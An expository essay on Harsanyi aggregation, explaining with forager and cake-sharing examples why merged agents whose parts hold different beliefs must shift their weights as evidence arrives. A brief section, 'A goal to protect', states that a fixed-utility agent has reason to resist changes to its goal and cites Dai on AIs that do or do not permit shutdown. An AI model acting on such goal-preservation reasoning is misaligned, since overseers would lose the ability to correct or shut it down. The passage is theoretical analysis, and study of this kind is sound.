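# Harsanyi aggregation and shifting weights when subagents with different beliefs merge

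## Merged subagents and the question of a lasting compromise

Harsanyi aggregation combines the goals of several agents, here called *parties*, into the goal of a single *merged agent* that acts for all of them. Each party's goal is a numerical score for outcomes, and the merged agent pursues a weighted sum of those scores. The method is named after the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem yields fixed weights for parties that share the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that the weights must change as evidence comes in if the parties' beliefs differ. The parties can be nations, companies or people. They can also be parts of one larger agent, in which case they are usually called *subagents* or *drives*.

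Suppose a forager, such as an animal or a robot, has two drives. The food drive expects a quiet valley, and the safety drive expects a leopard there. Each morning the forager looks for tracks at the waterhole, then chooses between the valley, which is rich but exposed, and a poorer slope close to home. On the first day, the two drives compromise on how much each will count. Over the next thousand mornings, the food drive predicts some of the evidence better and the safety drive predicts some of it better. Does the compromise still hold after that?

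### What a drive wants and what it expects

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Say the food drive's utility is 0 for an empty basket, 6 for half a basket and 10 for a full one. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The near slope always yields half a basket, so its expected utility is 6. The far valley yields a full basket on 80% of days and an empty one on the rest, so its expected utility is 8. The food drive therefore favours the valley.

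John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Hänni (2023) lists the conditions in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). Given three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and worst is as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same further gamble into two others does not change which one the agent prefers (independence). With continuity, each utility can be defined by a gamble. For example, half a basket scores 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 because the food drive is indifferent between half a basket for certain and a 60% chance of a full one.

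The theorem concerns only behaviour. As Hänni notes, it does not imply that the agent has the inner structure of a utility maximiser, or even a concept of utility. It also does not fix a scale for utility. Doubling all of the food drive's utilities, or adding 5 to each, would change none of its choices, so preferences alone do not determine how much one point of the food drive's utility counts against one point of the safety drive's. The merged agent's objective sets this by multiplying each party's expected utility by a number called its *weight*.

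In von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up, the probabilities are given with the gambles, as they are with dice. At the waterhole, each drive has to supply its own. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a party assigns before the merged agent observes anything. Suppose both drives accept that a resident leopard would leave tracks on 60% of mornings, and that without one, some passing animal would leave them on 10%. The food drive's prior puts the chance of a resident leopard at 10%, and the safety drive's puts it at 70%. The food drive therefore expects tracks on the first morning with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. For the safety drive, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

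These beliefs change according to *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If tracks appear, the food drive's probability for the leopard rises from 10% to 40% (0.06 divided by 0.15), and the safety drive's rises from 70% to about 93%.

The *likelihood ratio* compares the drives as forecasters by dividing the probability the food drive gave to what happened by the probability the safety drive gave to it. On the first morning, the ratio is 15/45, or one third, if there are tracks, and 85/55, or about 1.55 in the food drive's favour, if there are none. Ratios from successive mornings multiply. After one set of tracks, the food drive gives a second set a probability of 30% and the safety drive gives it about 57%, so two mornings of tracks bring the combined ratio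 down to about 0.18.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, combines these pieces into one description of a decision problem that runs over time. The world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. At each step the agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the forager's problem, the hidden state includes the leopard, the observation is tracks or no tracks, and the action is going to the valley or the slope.

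Critch gives each party its own POMDP, which contains the states the party considers possible, its probabilities for how one state leads to the next and for what the agent would observe in each state, and a utility function over the whole sequence of states. Two POMDPs are *compatible* if they have the same actions, observations and number of steps. Any plan for one is then also a plan for the other. Everything else may differ, including the possible states.

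If we describe a drive as a pair of beliefs and utility, the food drive is the basket scores together with the 10% prior, and a drive with the same scores and a 70% prior would count as a different party. Critch mostly has in mind nations, or a couple who share a household robot, but he briefly applies the idea to a single person. Someone who implicitly acted on a mixture of such outlooks would come to favour one utility function as evidence came in, and this might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. The drives of a real mind may not hold separate beliefs at all.

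### What the drives agree on

The drives have to agree on a *policy*, a rule that sets what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. With two possible observations and two possible actions each morning, the policy has to cover 42 histories over just three mornings.

The first morning alone is enough to show how the choice works. Let the safety drive's utility be 10 for a day without injury and 0 for a day with one. A leopard, if there is one, injures the forager on half of its trips to the far valley and never on the near slope, and has no effect on the basket. Each drive rates the policies by its own prior:

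| Policy for the first morning | Food drive's expected utility | Safety drive's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Far valley in any case | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Far valley if there are no tracks, near slope if there are | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Near slope in any case | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Stay at home | 0.0 | 10.0 |

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. Staying at home is not Pareto optimal, since the near slope is better for the food drive and no worse for the safety drive. The other three policies are Pareto optimal *ex ante*, meaning that each drive evaluates them by its own prior, before the first observation. Critch's formal definition is slightly weaker and excludes a policy only if some alternative is better for both parties. Staying at home would count as Pareto optimal under that definition, because no policy gives the safety drive more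 than 10.

Pareto optimality has little to do with fairness. As Critch points out, a policy that serves the first party with no regard for the second is Pareto optimal too. The weights determine which of these policies is chosen. With equal weights, the middle policy scores highest, at 16.3 points against 16 for the near slope and 14.5 for the far valley. A moderate shift in the weights is enough to change what the forager does. Once the safety drive's weight exceeds the food drive's by a little over a fifth, the best policy is to go to the near slope whether or not there are tracks.

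### Adding utility functions together

In writing on AI, the idea of merging agents by adding their utility functions goes back at least to July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted it to a mailing list. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this, but the managers of the merged company may serve their own interests. Two AI systems could avoid that problem by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it. Systems that couldn't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined function, provided that someone could verify and enforce the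 deal.

In a closing note for "nit-picking decision theorists", Dai wrote that the new system would use a linear combination of the priors and, separately, a linear combination of the utility functions. With equal weights, the forager would assign a 40% probability to a leopard and use that figure to weigh the risk of injury, although the safety drive's own prior is 70%. Critch's result instead requires using each party's own beliefs to estimate how well a policy serves that party.

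In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, advised agents who meet, especially if they are likely to meet again, to put their utility functions on a common scale, add them and both maximise the sum. His scale puts 0 at what a party would get without a deal and 1 at what it would get if it controlled all of the other party's decisions. He applied it to a galactic republic and a slug that owns, at most, one leaf. The republic could gain only the leaf, so the scale stretches that tiny gain to a full point. The slug could gain a galaxy, so its utility function shrinks and the republic's wishes dominate the sum.

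Dai objected in the discussion that followed. Suppose Alice and Carol both value resources linearly and Alice owns slightly more. Her utility function then gets a slightly larger multiplier, and the sum is greatest when she receives everything. Armstrong accepted the example and replied that any method that maximises a sum will almost always pick one end of a straight line of options. This is a drawback for a compromise that has to last, because when utilities are linear and the weights are nearly balanced, a very small change in the weights can shift all the resources from one party to the other.

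Armstrong also argued that the merged goal should be a weighted sum, and *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan 2013) restates the argument. It assumes that the agent can randomise, so that for any two policies there is a third which follows the first with some probability and otherwise the second. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with no negative weights. Nisan applied the theorem to one person torn between several aims, such as her own welfare, her family's and the survival of civilisation. Her case is close to the forager's, except that she has many utility functions and only one set of beliefs.

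Dai also objected that a procedure that picks a Pareto-optimal outcome in each situation may need different weights in each, in which case no single weighted sum describes it. Nisan answered that an agent with a prior over the situations it will meet can choose one policy for all of them today, and that this choice has a single set of weights. The answer works, but it makes the weights depend on the prior. As a result, a policy that looks like an improvement on every count under today's beliefs may not have looked like one under yesterday's, and it is unclear which beliefs should decide. Nisan credits this point to Dai and others in an addendum.

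The difficulty grows when the subagents start with different priors. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, still expected AI systems to cooperate by means such as combining their utility functions. In the comments, however, he pointed out that Armstrong's argument leaves out differing priors and logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that an agent could in principle work out by calculation. He thought both leave it unclear what the merged utility function would look like, or whether the merged system would maximise expected utility at all. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) had already addressed differing priors, again finding that fixed weights work only for parties with a common prior. Parties without one are easy to find. For example, *New paper*, the announcement of Critch's result by the Machine Intelligence Research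 Institute (MIRI), where he worked, mentions that AI developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how difficult alignment is.

### A goal to protect

An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to resist changes to it, because a successor with a different function would make worse choices by the standard of the present one. This reasoning assumes that the agent has a single function to protect. The forager has one if its compromise is a sum with fixed weights. It then pursues the same sum every day, and changing the weights would change its goal.

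Tampering is harder to define when weights respond to observations. An engineer who freezes the forager's weights on day 300 may believe she is protecting its goal from drift. But if the drives agreed on the first day that the weights should follow the evidence, she has broken their agreement. Attitudes to modification may even limit which agents can merge. Dai argued that an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with one that does not allow this, or allows it in a different way.

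How stable the forager's goal is therefore depends on how the ratio of the two weights changes over those thousand mornings. The ratio may stay where the drives set it on the first day. It may move for a while and then settle near a new value at which both drives still count. It may keep shifting, favoring food at some times and safety at others, without ever settling. Or one drive's weight may shrink toward zero, so that the forager ends up acting for the other drive alone.

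## Harsanyi's theorem and fixed weights

Harsanyi's theorem, which he published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), concerned a society and an observer who judges what is best for it. Applied to a merger, it has three premises. Each party maximises expected utility when it chooses among lotteries, and the merged agent does the same over the same lotteries. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged agent is indifferent too. The merged agent's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

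W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c

Indifference alone allows negative weights. An agent that maximised *minus* the sum of the drives' utilities would be indifferent whenever both drives were, but would work against both of them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that non-negative weights can be chosen under a stronger premise, that the merged agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every party does. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, also require the agent to prefer a lottery that is better for one party and no worse for the rest, in which case the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

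A lottery here is a gamble whose chances everyone accepts, such as a coin toss. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) lists this agreement as an implicit assumption of the theorem. The assumption fails when the parties assign different probabilities to the same outcomes.

### Why the utilities add up

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), but later authors supplied sound ones. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit shared between two people, and their argument carries over to the forager. Its worst outcome is an empty basket and an injury, so let the merged agent's utility for that be 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

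| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Full basket, no injury | Empty basket, injury |
| Gamble B | Full basket, injury | Empty basket, no injury |

Both gambles give the food drive a 50% chance of a full basket and the safety drive a 50% chance of no injury. Each drive is indifferent between them, so the merged agent must be too. Its utility for a full basket without injury therefore equals its utility for a full basket with an injury plus its utility for an empty basket without one, with no bonus for satisfying both drives at once.

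The same reasoning covers outcomes in between. The food drive is indifferent between half a basket and a 60% chance of a full one. If the forager is injured either way, the safety drive is indifferent too. The merged agent must then value half a basket at 60% of a full one, so its utility rises in proportion to the food drive's. The food drive's weight is the merged agent's utility for a full basket with an injury, divided by 10.

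Under the indifference premise, the merged agent's expected utility depends only on the parties' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each party's expected utility and the merged agent's in the same proportions. The merged agent's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, plus a constant.

Hänni gives a shorter proof in which each utility function is a vector with one number per outcome. If part of the merged agent's vector were at right angles to all of the parties' vectors and to the vector of ones, a small shift of probability in that direction would leave every party indifferent but not the merged agent, which contradicts the premise. Hänni doubts that the premise fits every collective, and thinks a human mind divided into subagents may well have preferences that it does not hold on behalf of any of them. For example, a forager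 might like taking the same path every day, but not for the sake of food or safety. A weak preference of this sort has a limited effect, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to nearly linear aggregation.

The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects that the premises look harmless individually but are very demanding together. Its example is a traveller who cares only about a holiday's distance and duration. If we define the distance and duration of a lottery between two holidays as averages, the same argument implies that the traveller values holidays by adding distance to duration. Most travellers don't, and the result would also depend on whether we measured distance in kilometres or on a logarithmic scale. The objection has force against reading the sum as a measure of moral goodness. It is weaker against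 a merger of expected-utility maximisers, because a party's utility is by construction the quantity whose average it cares about. Still, the merged agent can't give extra credit for an even split between the parties, which some parties might want.

### The supporting line

When parties only need to agree on one policy, a weighted sum follows from fewer premises, as in Nisan's fungibility theorem. To see why the theorem holds, we can plot each policy as a point, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable points form a convex set.

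The Pareto-optimal points lie on the upper right edge of this set. Because the set is convex, a straight line can touch it at any such point and leave the whole set on one side. All points on that line have the same value of w₁x + w₂y, and its slope is −w₁/w₂. No achievable point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum. The ratio w₁/w₂ is therefore the number of units of the second party's utility that the merged agent would give up for one unit of the first's. The argument does not require the merged agent to have preferences over lotteries it will never face.

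Suppose two parties can choose among three options, and the first party's weight is w, which leaves 1 − w for the second:

| Option | First party | Second party | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the first | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Favour the second | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

The merged agent chooses the compromise for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. The ratio of the weights can therefore rise more than fivefold, from 3/7 to 7/3, without changing the agent's choice. At w = 0.7, the supporting line lies along the edge from (7, 7) to (10, 0), and the compromise ties with the first option and every lottery between them. Above 0.7, the agent chooses the first option, and the second party gets nothing.

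The farther the compromise lies beyond the line between the extremes, the wider the range of weights that select it. If it gave each party only 5, it would lie on that line, tie with both extremes at a weight of 0.5, and lose to one of them at any other weight. If it gave each party 4, no weights would select it, since a coin toss between the extremes gives each party 5 on average. On a smoothly curved edge, by contrast, every change in the weights moves the chosen point a little.

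The forager's options for the first morning resemble the three in the table. Its middle policy, visiting the valley only if there are no tracks, wins when the food drive has between about 45% and 87.5% of the total weight.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi proved that weights exist but did not determine their values, which depend partly on the scales chosen for the utility functions. If we double the first party's utilities in the table, the compromise wins for weights between about 0.18 and 0.54 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. If we also halve the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's, every choice is the same as before. Any set of positive weights becomes equal under some choice of scales, so equal weights are not a neutral starting point. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepted that we cannot add people's utilities unless they are in the same units.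 He thought we can compare them, if imperfectly, as when we decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket.

One way to fix the scales is to set each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then add the scaled utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from different axioms. One takes the best and worst from the options currently available, and the other from all the options possible in the setting. Their example of a monopolist selling to equal numbers of students and adults shows how much the scale matters. If the monopolist charges each group its own price, the students get a benefit worth $10,000 and the adults get $61,250. If it has to charge everyone the same price, the students get $2,500 and the adults get $80,000. In dollars, the single price is better, at $82,500 against $71,250. On the 0-to-1 scales, moving to the single price lowers the students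 from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults only from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices are better.

Even with fixed scales, more than one set of weights may fit the merged agent's behavior. If both drives had the same utility function, the agent would behave identically however they split the weight. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin discuss a condition that rules this out. For each party, there must be two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that party is not. The forager meets this condition because two trips can carry the same risk of injury but yield different baskets. Its weights are therefore unique up to a common factor, so only their ratio matters.

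Giving the food drive zero weight causes a different problem. The agent would then have no reason to choose the near slope over staying at home, which is why staying at home passes Critch's weaker test of Pareto optimality. With any positive weight on the food drive, the agent would prefer the near slope.

Ties are harder to resolve where the Pareto frontier is flat. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about AI that would serve everyone's preferences, described two agents. One wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 90% turned into staples. Each gets 1 point if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A fair deal is a coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. With equal weights, a universe of paperclips, a universe of staples and the coin toss all have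 the same weighted sum. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, so no weights make the merged agent insist on the toss. If it picked paperclips, the agent that wants staples would get 0, which is less than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting.

Another commenter proposed that the agents toss the coin first and then build a maximiser for whoever wins. The reply was that this technically works, but the agents have to find the fair outcome themselves, and the machine they build doesn't embody their joint preferences. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to curve the edge, so that the weights can single out one point.

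### Weights from a bargain

The parties can also start from an outcome they would both accept and work back to the weights. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution selects the achievable outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, where a party's fallback is what it would get without a deal.

If the gains at that point are g₁ and g₂, a small move that changes the first party's utility by Δ₁ and the second's by Δ₂ changes the product by about g₂Δ₁ + g₁Δ₂. No achievable move can make this positive, because the product is already at its maximum. The point therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities with weights in the ratio g₂ to g₁, or 1/g₁ to 1/g₂, so each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain.

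In the example with three options, let the second party's fallback be 0 and vary the first party's:

| First party's fallback | Nash's solution | Gains | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7, 7) | 7 and 7 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | (7, 7) | 4 and 7 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| 5 | (7.5, 5.8) | 2.5 and 5.8 | 0.70 and 0.30 |

The party that gains less from the deal gets the larger weight, because it has less to lose if talks fail and is therefore in a stronger position. Multiplying each party's gain by its weight makes the two gains equal. As Rachmilevitch recounts, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that, under some scaling, both maximises the sum of utilities and equalises them. If we double a party's utilities, its gain doubles and its weight halves, so the merged agent's behaviour stays the same.

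A better fallback brings a larger weight, so the parties have a reason to exaggerate their fallbacks, as Critch warns. If the first party overstated its fallback as 3 instead of 0, it would gain weight but no utility, because the merged agent would still choose (7, 7). Overstating it as 5 would raise the party's expected utility to 7.5.

The last row also has a flat edge, and the bargain there is a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the compromise and a 1/6 chance of the first party's favourite. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, all the points on that edge tie, so the parties have to write the lottery into the policy itself. For the same reason, Nash's solution does not always match an expected-utility maximiser's top choice, as Peitler and Schlag point out. Its weights depend on the fallbacks and the available options. If the forager's drives bargained every morning, their weights could change with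 the day's options even if neither drive learned anything about leopards. To get one set of weights, they have to bargain once, over policies for the whole thousand mornings.

### Why evidence cannot move the weights

Suppose now that the drives have agreed on weights and share the same beliefs. Both use the same probability P(o) for each observation o, and both would revise their beliefs in the same way after seeing it. The objective they agreed on is then the expectation of a single utility function, which splits into one term for each possible observation:

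w₁E[U₁] + w₂E[U₂] = E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂] = Σ P(o) · E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | o]

The policy can prescribe a different action for each observation, so it does best by making every term as large as possible. P(o) multiplies the whole term, so it doesn't affect which action is best. After any observation, the forager maximises the same weighted sum as before, using its updated beliefs. The same argument applies every later morning, and this is how Critch obtains Harsanyi's formula as a special case of his theorem. If the drives assigned different probabilities to o, there would be no common factor to drop.

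If both drives put the chance of a resident leopard at 40%, they both expect tracks on 30% of first mornings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not tracks appear. If tracks appear, the chance of a leopard rises to 80%. With equal weights, the far valley then scores 8 for food and 6 for safety, a total of 14, less than the near slope's 16. If there are no tracks, the chance falls to about 23% and the valley scores higher than the slope, at roughly 16.9.

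If the forager saw tracks every day, it would keep to the near slope, and an observer might conclude that the safety drive had come to count for more than the food drive. The observer could check by looking at how much risk the forager accepts. The valley offers two extra points of food on average, and an injury lowers safety by ten points, so with equal weights the forager goes to the valley whenever the chance of injury is below 20%. That threshold stays the same however many days pass.

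## Why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ

When the parties' beliefs differ, an agent with fixed weights can serve both of them worse than another policy would. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and decide who eats it. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice assigns a 90% probability to the cake looking red to the robot's sensors and 10% to it looking green, while Bob assigns the reverse. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows the other's beliefs but is not swayed by them.

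The robot could split the cake whatever it sees, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob by his own probabilities, so both prefer this policy to the split. It may not be a good bargain, since they can't both be right about the colour. If they agreed that red and green were equally likely, the policy would be worth only 15 to each, and both would rather split. Both prefer the policy only if each gives their own colour a probability above two thirds.

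The colour becomes relevant to the robot only because its owners disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year may not affect anything else the bettors do, but whoever holds the stakes needs to know it.

### No fixed weight places the bet

Suppose the robot gives Alice a fixed weight r and Bob 1 − r, looks at the cake, and then maximises the weighted sum. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 for any r. The colour appears in none of these scores, because by the time the robot chooses, nothing about who gets what is uncertain. Critch's proof goes through the possible values of r:

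| Alice's weight r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits, or gives Bob the whole cake | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits, or gives Alice the whole cake | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

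The proof needs the second and fourth rows because the robot could use the colour to break a tie. At r = 1/3, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob a green one, which is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. Alice does best if the robot breaks the tie by always splitting, but even then she gets only 20. (The printed proof mistakenly puts her maximum at the opposite tie-break, where Bob always gets everything, but the conclusion stands.) If half a cake were worth 15 instead of 20, all three options would tie at r = 1/2. The robot could then place the bet by letting the colour break the tie, although its weights would not require it to.

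The supporting-line argument for weighted sums still works here if we apply it before the robot looks. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and the split scores 40. But we can't keep the weights equal after the observation. In the equally weighted sum, Alice's utility from the robot's choice after red is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so a robot that sees red should count her utility nine times as heavily as his.

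Fixed weights work in some problems. On the forager's first morning, the best policy under equal weights was to visit the valley only if there were no tracks. If the forager kept the weights equal after looking and used each drive's own updated beliefs, it would always stay on the slope. Even without tracks, the valley would score 8 for food and about 7.5 for safety, for a total of about 15.5 against the slope's 16. But any fixed weight on food between about 56% and 70% would reproduce the policy the drives chose. The cake problem is harder because the robot has to switch from one extreme to the other, and whenever the weights are close enough to equal to make such a switch plausible, splitting the cake scores higher than either extreme.

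### One prior and one utility function

Perhaps the robot would do better with its own estimate of the colour, somewhere between Alice's and Bob's. Economists had examined this possibility decades before Critch, as part of a larger question about Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi took the chances as given. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an agent instead chooses between *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, it behaves as if it had both a utility function and a probability for each state. Agents can differ in these probabilities, as people who bet on horses usually do (Mongin and Pivato's example).

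Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, looked for a rule that would turn any group into a single agent of this kind. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
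- The whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality.

They proved that a rule for combining beliefs can meet all four conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's.

An example in Billot and Qu (2022), *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, illustrates the problem. One party gives an event a probability of 85% and the other gives it 15%. If they accept a certain gamble, the first party gains 1 and the second loses 5 if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both want to accept. Suppose a merged agent has a single probability for the event, between 15% and 85%, and fixed weights on the two utilities. It accepts the gamble only if it puts more than 97% of the weight on one party and nearly shares that party's probability. If the loss is 5.6, both parties still want to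 accept, but the weight has to exceed 99.7%. To accept every such gamble that both parties want, the merged agent has to put all the weight on one party and adopt that party's probability.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring a rule that works for every group. He took one given set of parties with preferences of Savage's kind and asked what a merged agent for them could look like. The version for two parties is in Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, which uses a variant of Savage's theory, due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which outcomes can be lotteries. It assumes that:

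- The merged agent and both parties each maximise expected utility with one prior and one utility function.
- All three utility functions are *state-independent*: an outcome has the same value whichever state of the world it occurs in.
- The parties' priors differ.
- Their utility functions are neither the same nor exact opposites, after any change of scale.

What follows depends on how much unanimity the merged agent has to respect:

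| Requirement on the merged agent | Result |
|---|---|
| It is indifferent whenever both parties are | It has one party's prior, and either that party's utility function or the exact opposite |
| It prefers one act to another whenever both parties do | It has one party's prior and utility function |
| It also prefers an act that is better for one party and no worse for the other | No such agent exists |

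The last row rules out even a dictator, because an agent that copied Alice would ignore Bob whenever Alice was indifferent.

The core of the proof is short. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's case, the merged agent's expected utility has to be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Choose some outcome that all three score as 0, and consider a prize worth u₁ to Alice and u₂ to Bob. If the merged agent gets the prize for certain, its utility is

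u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

If it gets the prize only when the cake is red, and 0 otherwise, each agent multiplies by its own probability of red, which gives

pu = w₁(0.9)u₁ + w₂(0.1)u₂

Multiplying the first equation by p and subtracting the second leaves

w₁(p − 0.9)u₁ + w₂(p − 0.1)u₂ = 0

This has to hold for every prize. Because Alice's and Bob's utilities are not proportional, the two terms can't cancel for all prizes, so each multiplier must be zero. Since p can't equal both 0.9 and 0.1, one of the weights must be zero, and the merged agent takes its prior and utility from the other party.

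With three or more parties, Mongin needs stronger assumptions. If no party's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, the merged agent must adopt a single party's prior. The same condition made the weights unique in Harsanyi's theorem. If no party's prior can be built from the others' in a similar way, the agent must adopt a single party's utility function, or its opposite under the weakest requirement. Without these assumptions, a real compromise sometimes exists.

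Allowing imprecise beliefs helps only a little. Suppose each party has a range of priors and prefers one act to another only if the first is better under every prior in that range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the merged agent can then give weight to everyone's tastes only if the parties' ranges all share at least one prior, as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recounts.

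### Which premise to give up

One option is to weaken the Pareto condition, which lets the merged agent combine the parties' beliefs separately from their utilities, as Dai proposed in 2008. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that a restricted form of the condition leads to a weighted average of the priors and a weighted sum of the utilities.

When a group averages its members' priors, its response to evidence depends on whether it averages or updates first. The drives' priors for a leopard, 10% and 70%, average 40%. If the forager sees tracks and updates that average, it arrives at 80%. If each drive updates first, to 40% and 93%, the average is only 67%. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) therefore also requires the group to update by Bayes' rule. Under further mild conditions, the only remaining rules still add utilities but combine beliefs by geometric averaging, which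 multiplies probabilities and takes roots. With equal shares, the forager then starts at about 34% and moves to about 75% after seeing tracks, whichever step comes first.

Mongin leans towards weakening the Pareto condition, though he calls his preference "highly qualified". In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, the merged agent is an insurer who consults a panel of experts. Mongin argues that people have authority over their own values but not over facts, so the insurer should examine the experts' probabilities even where they agree on a choice. He later called agreement reached for different reasons *spurious unanimity*, and in Mongin (2017) he denies that it has any normative standing. He also concedes that the line between values and facts is blurred. For instance, a fortune is worth much less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow.

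The insurer, however, is a separate person with his own judgements. Alice and Bob are designing a robot to act for them, and each evaluates the design by their own prior. A robot that averaged their beliefs would assign red a probability of 50% and, with equal weights, would always split the cake. Before switching it on, both owners would vote to replace it with one that placed the bet. Parties that insist on ex ante Pareto optimality therefore have to give up a different premise.

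### A utility that depends on whose model is true

The parties can give up the premise of state-independence. Mongin shows that if utilities may vary with the state of the world, the merged agent can maximise a positively weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, whatever their beliefs, and satisfy every version of the Pareto condition. *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2006) traces the conflict to two of Savage's axioms, each of which is on its own incompatible with the strong Pareto condition. Roughly, one requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever event has occurred, and the other requires that its choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize.

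Mongin criticizes this solution because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". He argues that once utilities vary with the state, an agent's choices no longer reveal its probabilities. The betting robot's choices fit a 50% probability of red, but they fit a 90% probability equally well if what happens to a green cake matters nine times as much to the robot as what happens to a red one. When Mongin added conditions that give each agent definite probabilities, parts of the impossibility returned.

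Critch's merged agent has definite probabilities because he builds them in. He describes it as facing a *mixture* of the parties' decision problems, which starts with a hidden coin flip. If the coin lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob. The chance of each side is that party's initial weight. A policy's expected utility in this mixture is exactly the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore those that are best for some bias of the coin.

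For the cake, the fair coin gives four cases:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's model is true | 45% | 5% |
| Bob's model is true | 5% | 45% |

If the robot sees red, there is a 45 in 50, or 90%, chance that Alice's model is true. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3. If the robot sees green, it should give the cake to Bob by the same calculation. The robot has one prior and one utility function throughout, and it places the bet without needing to break any ties.

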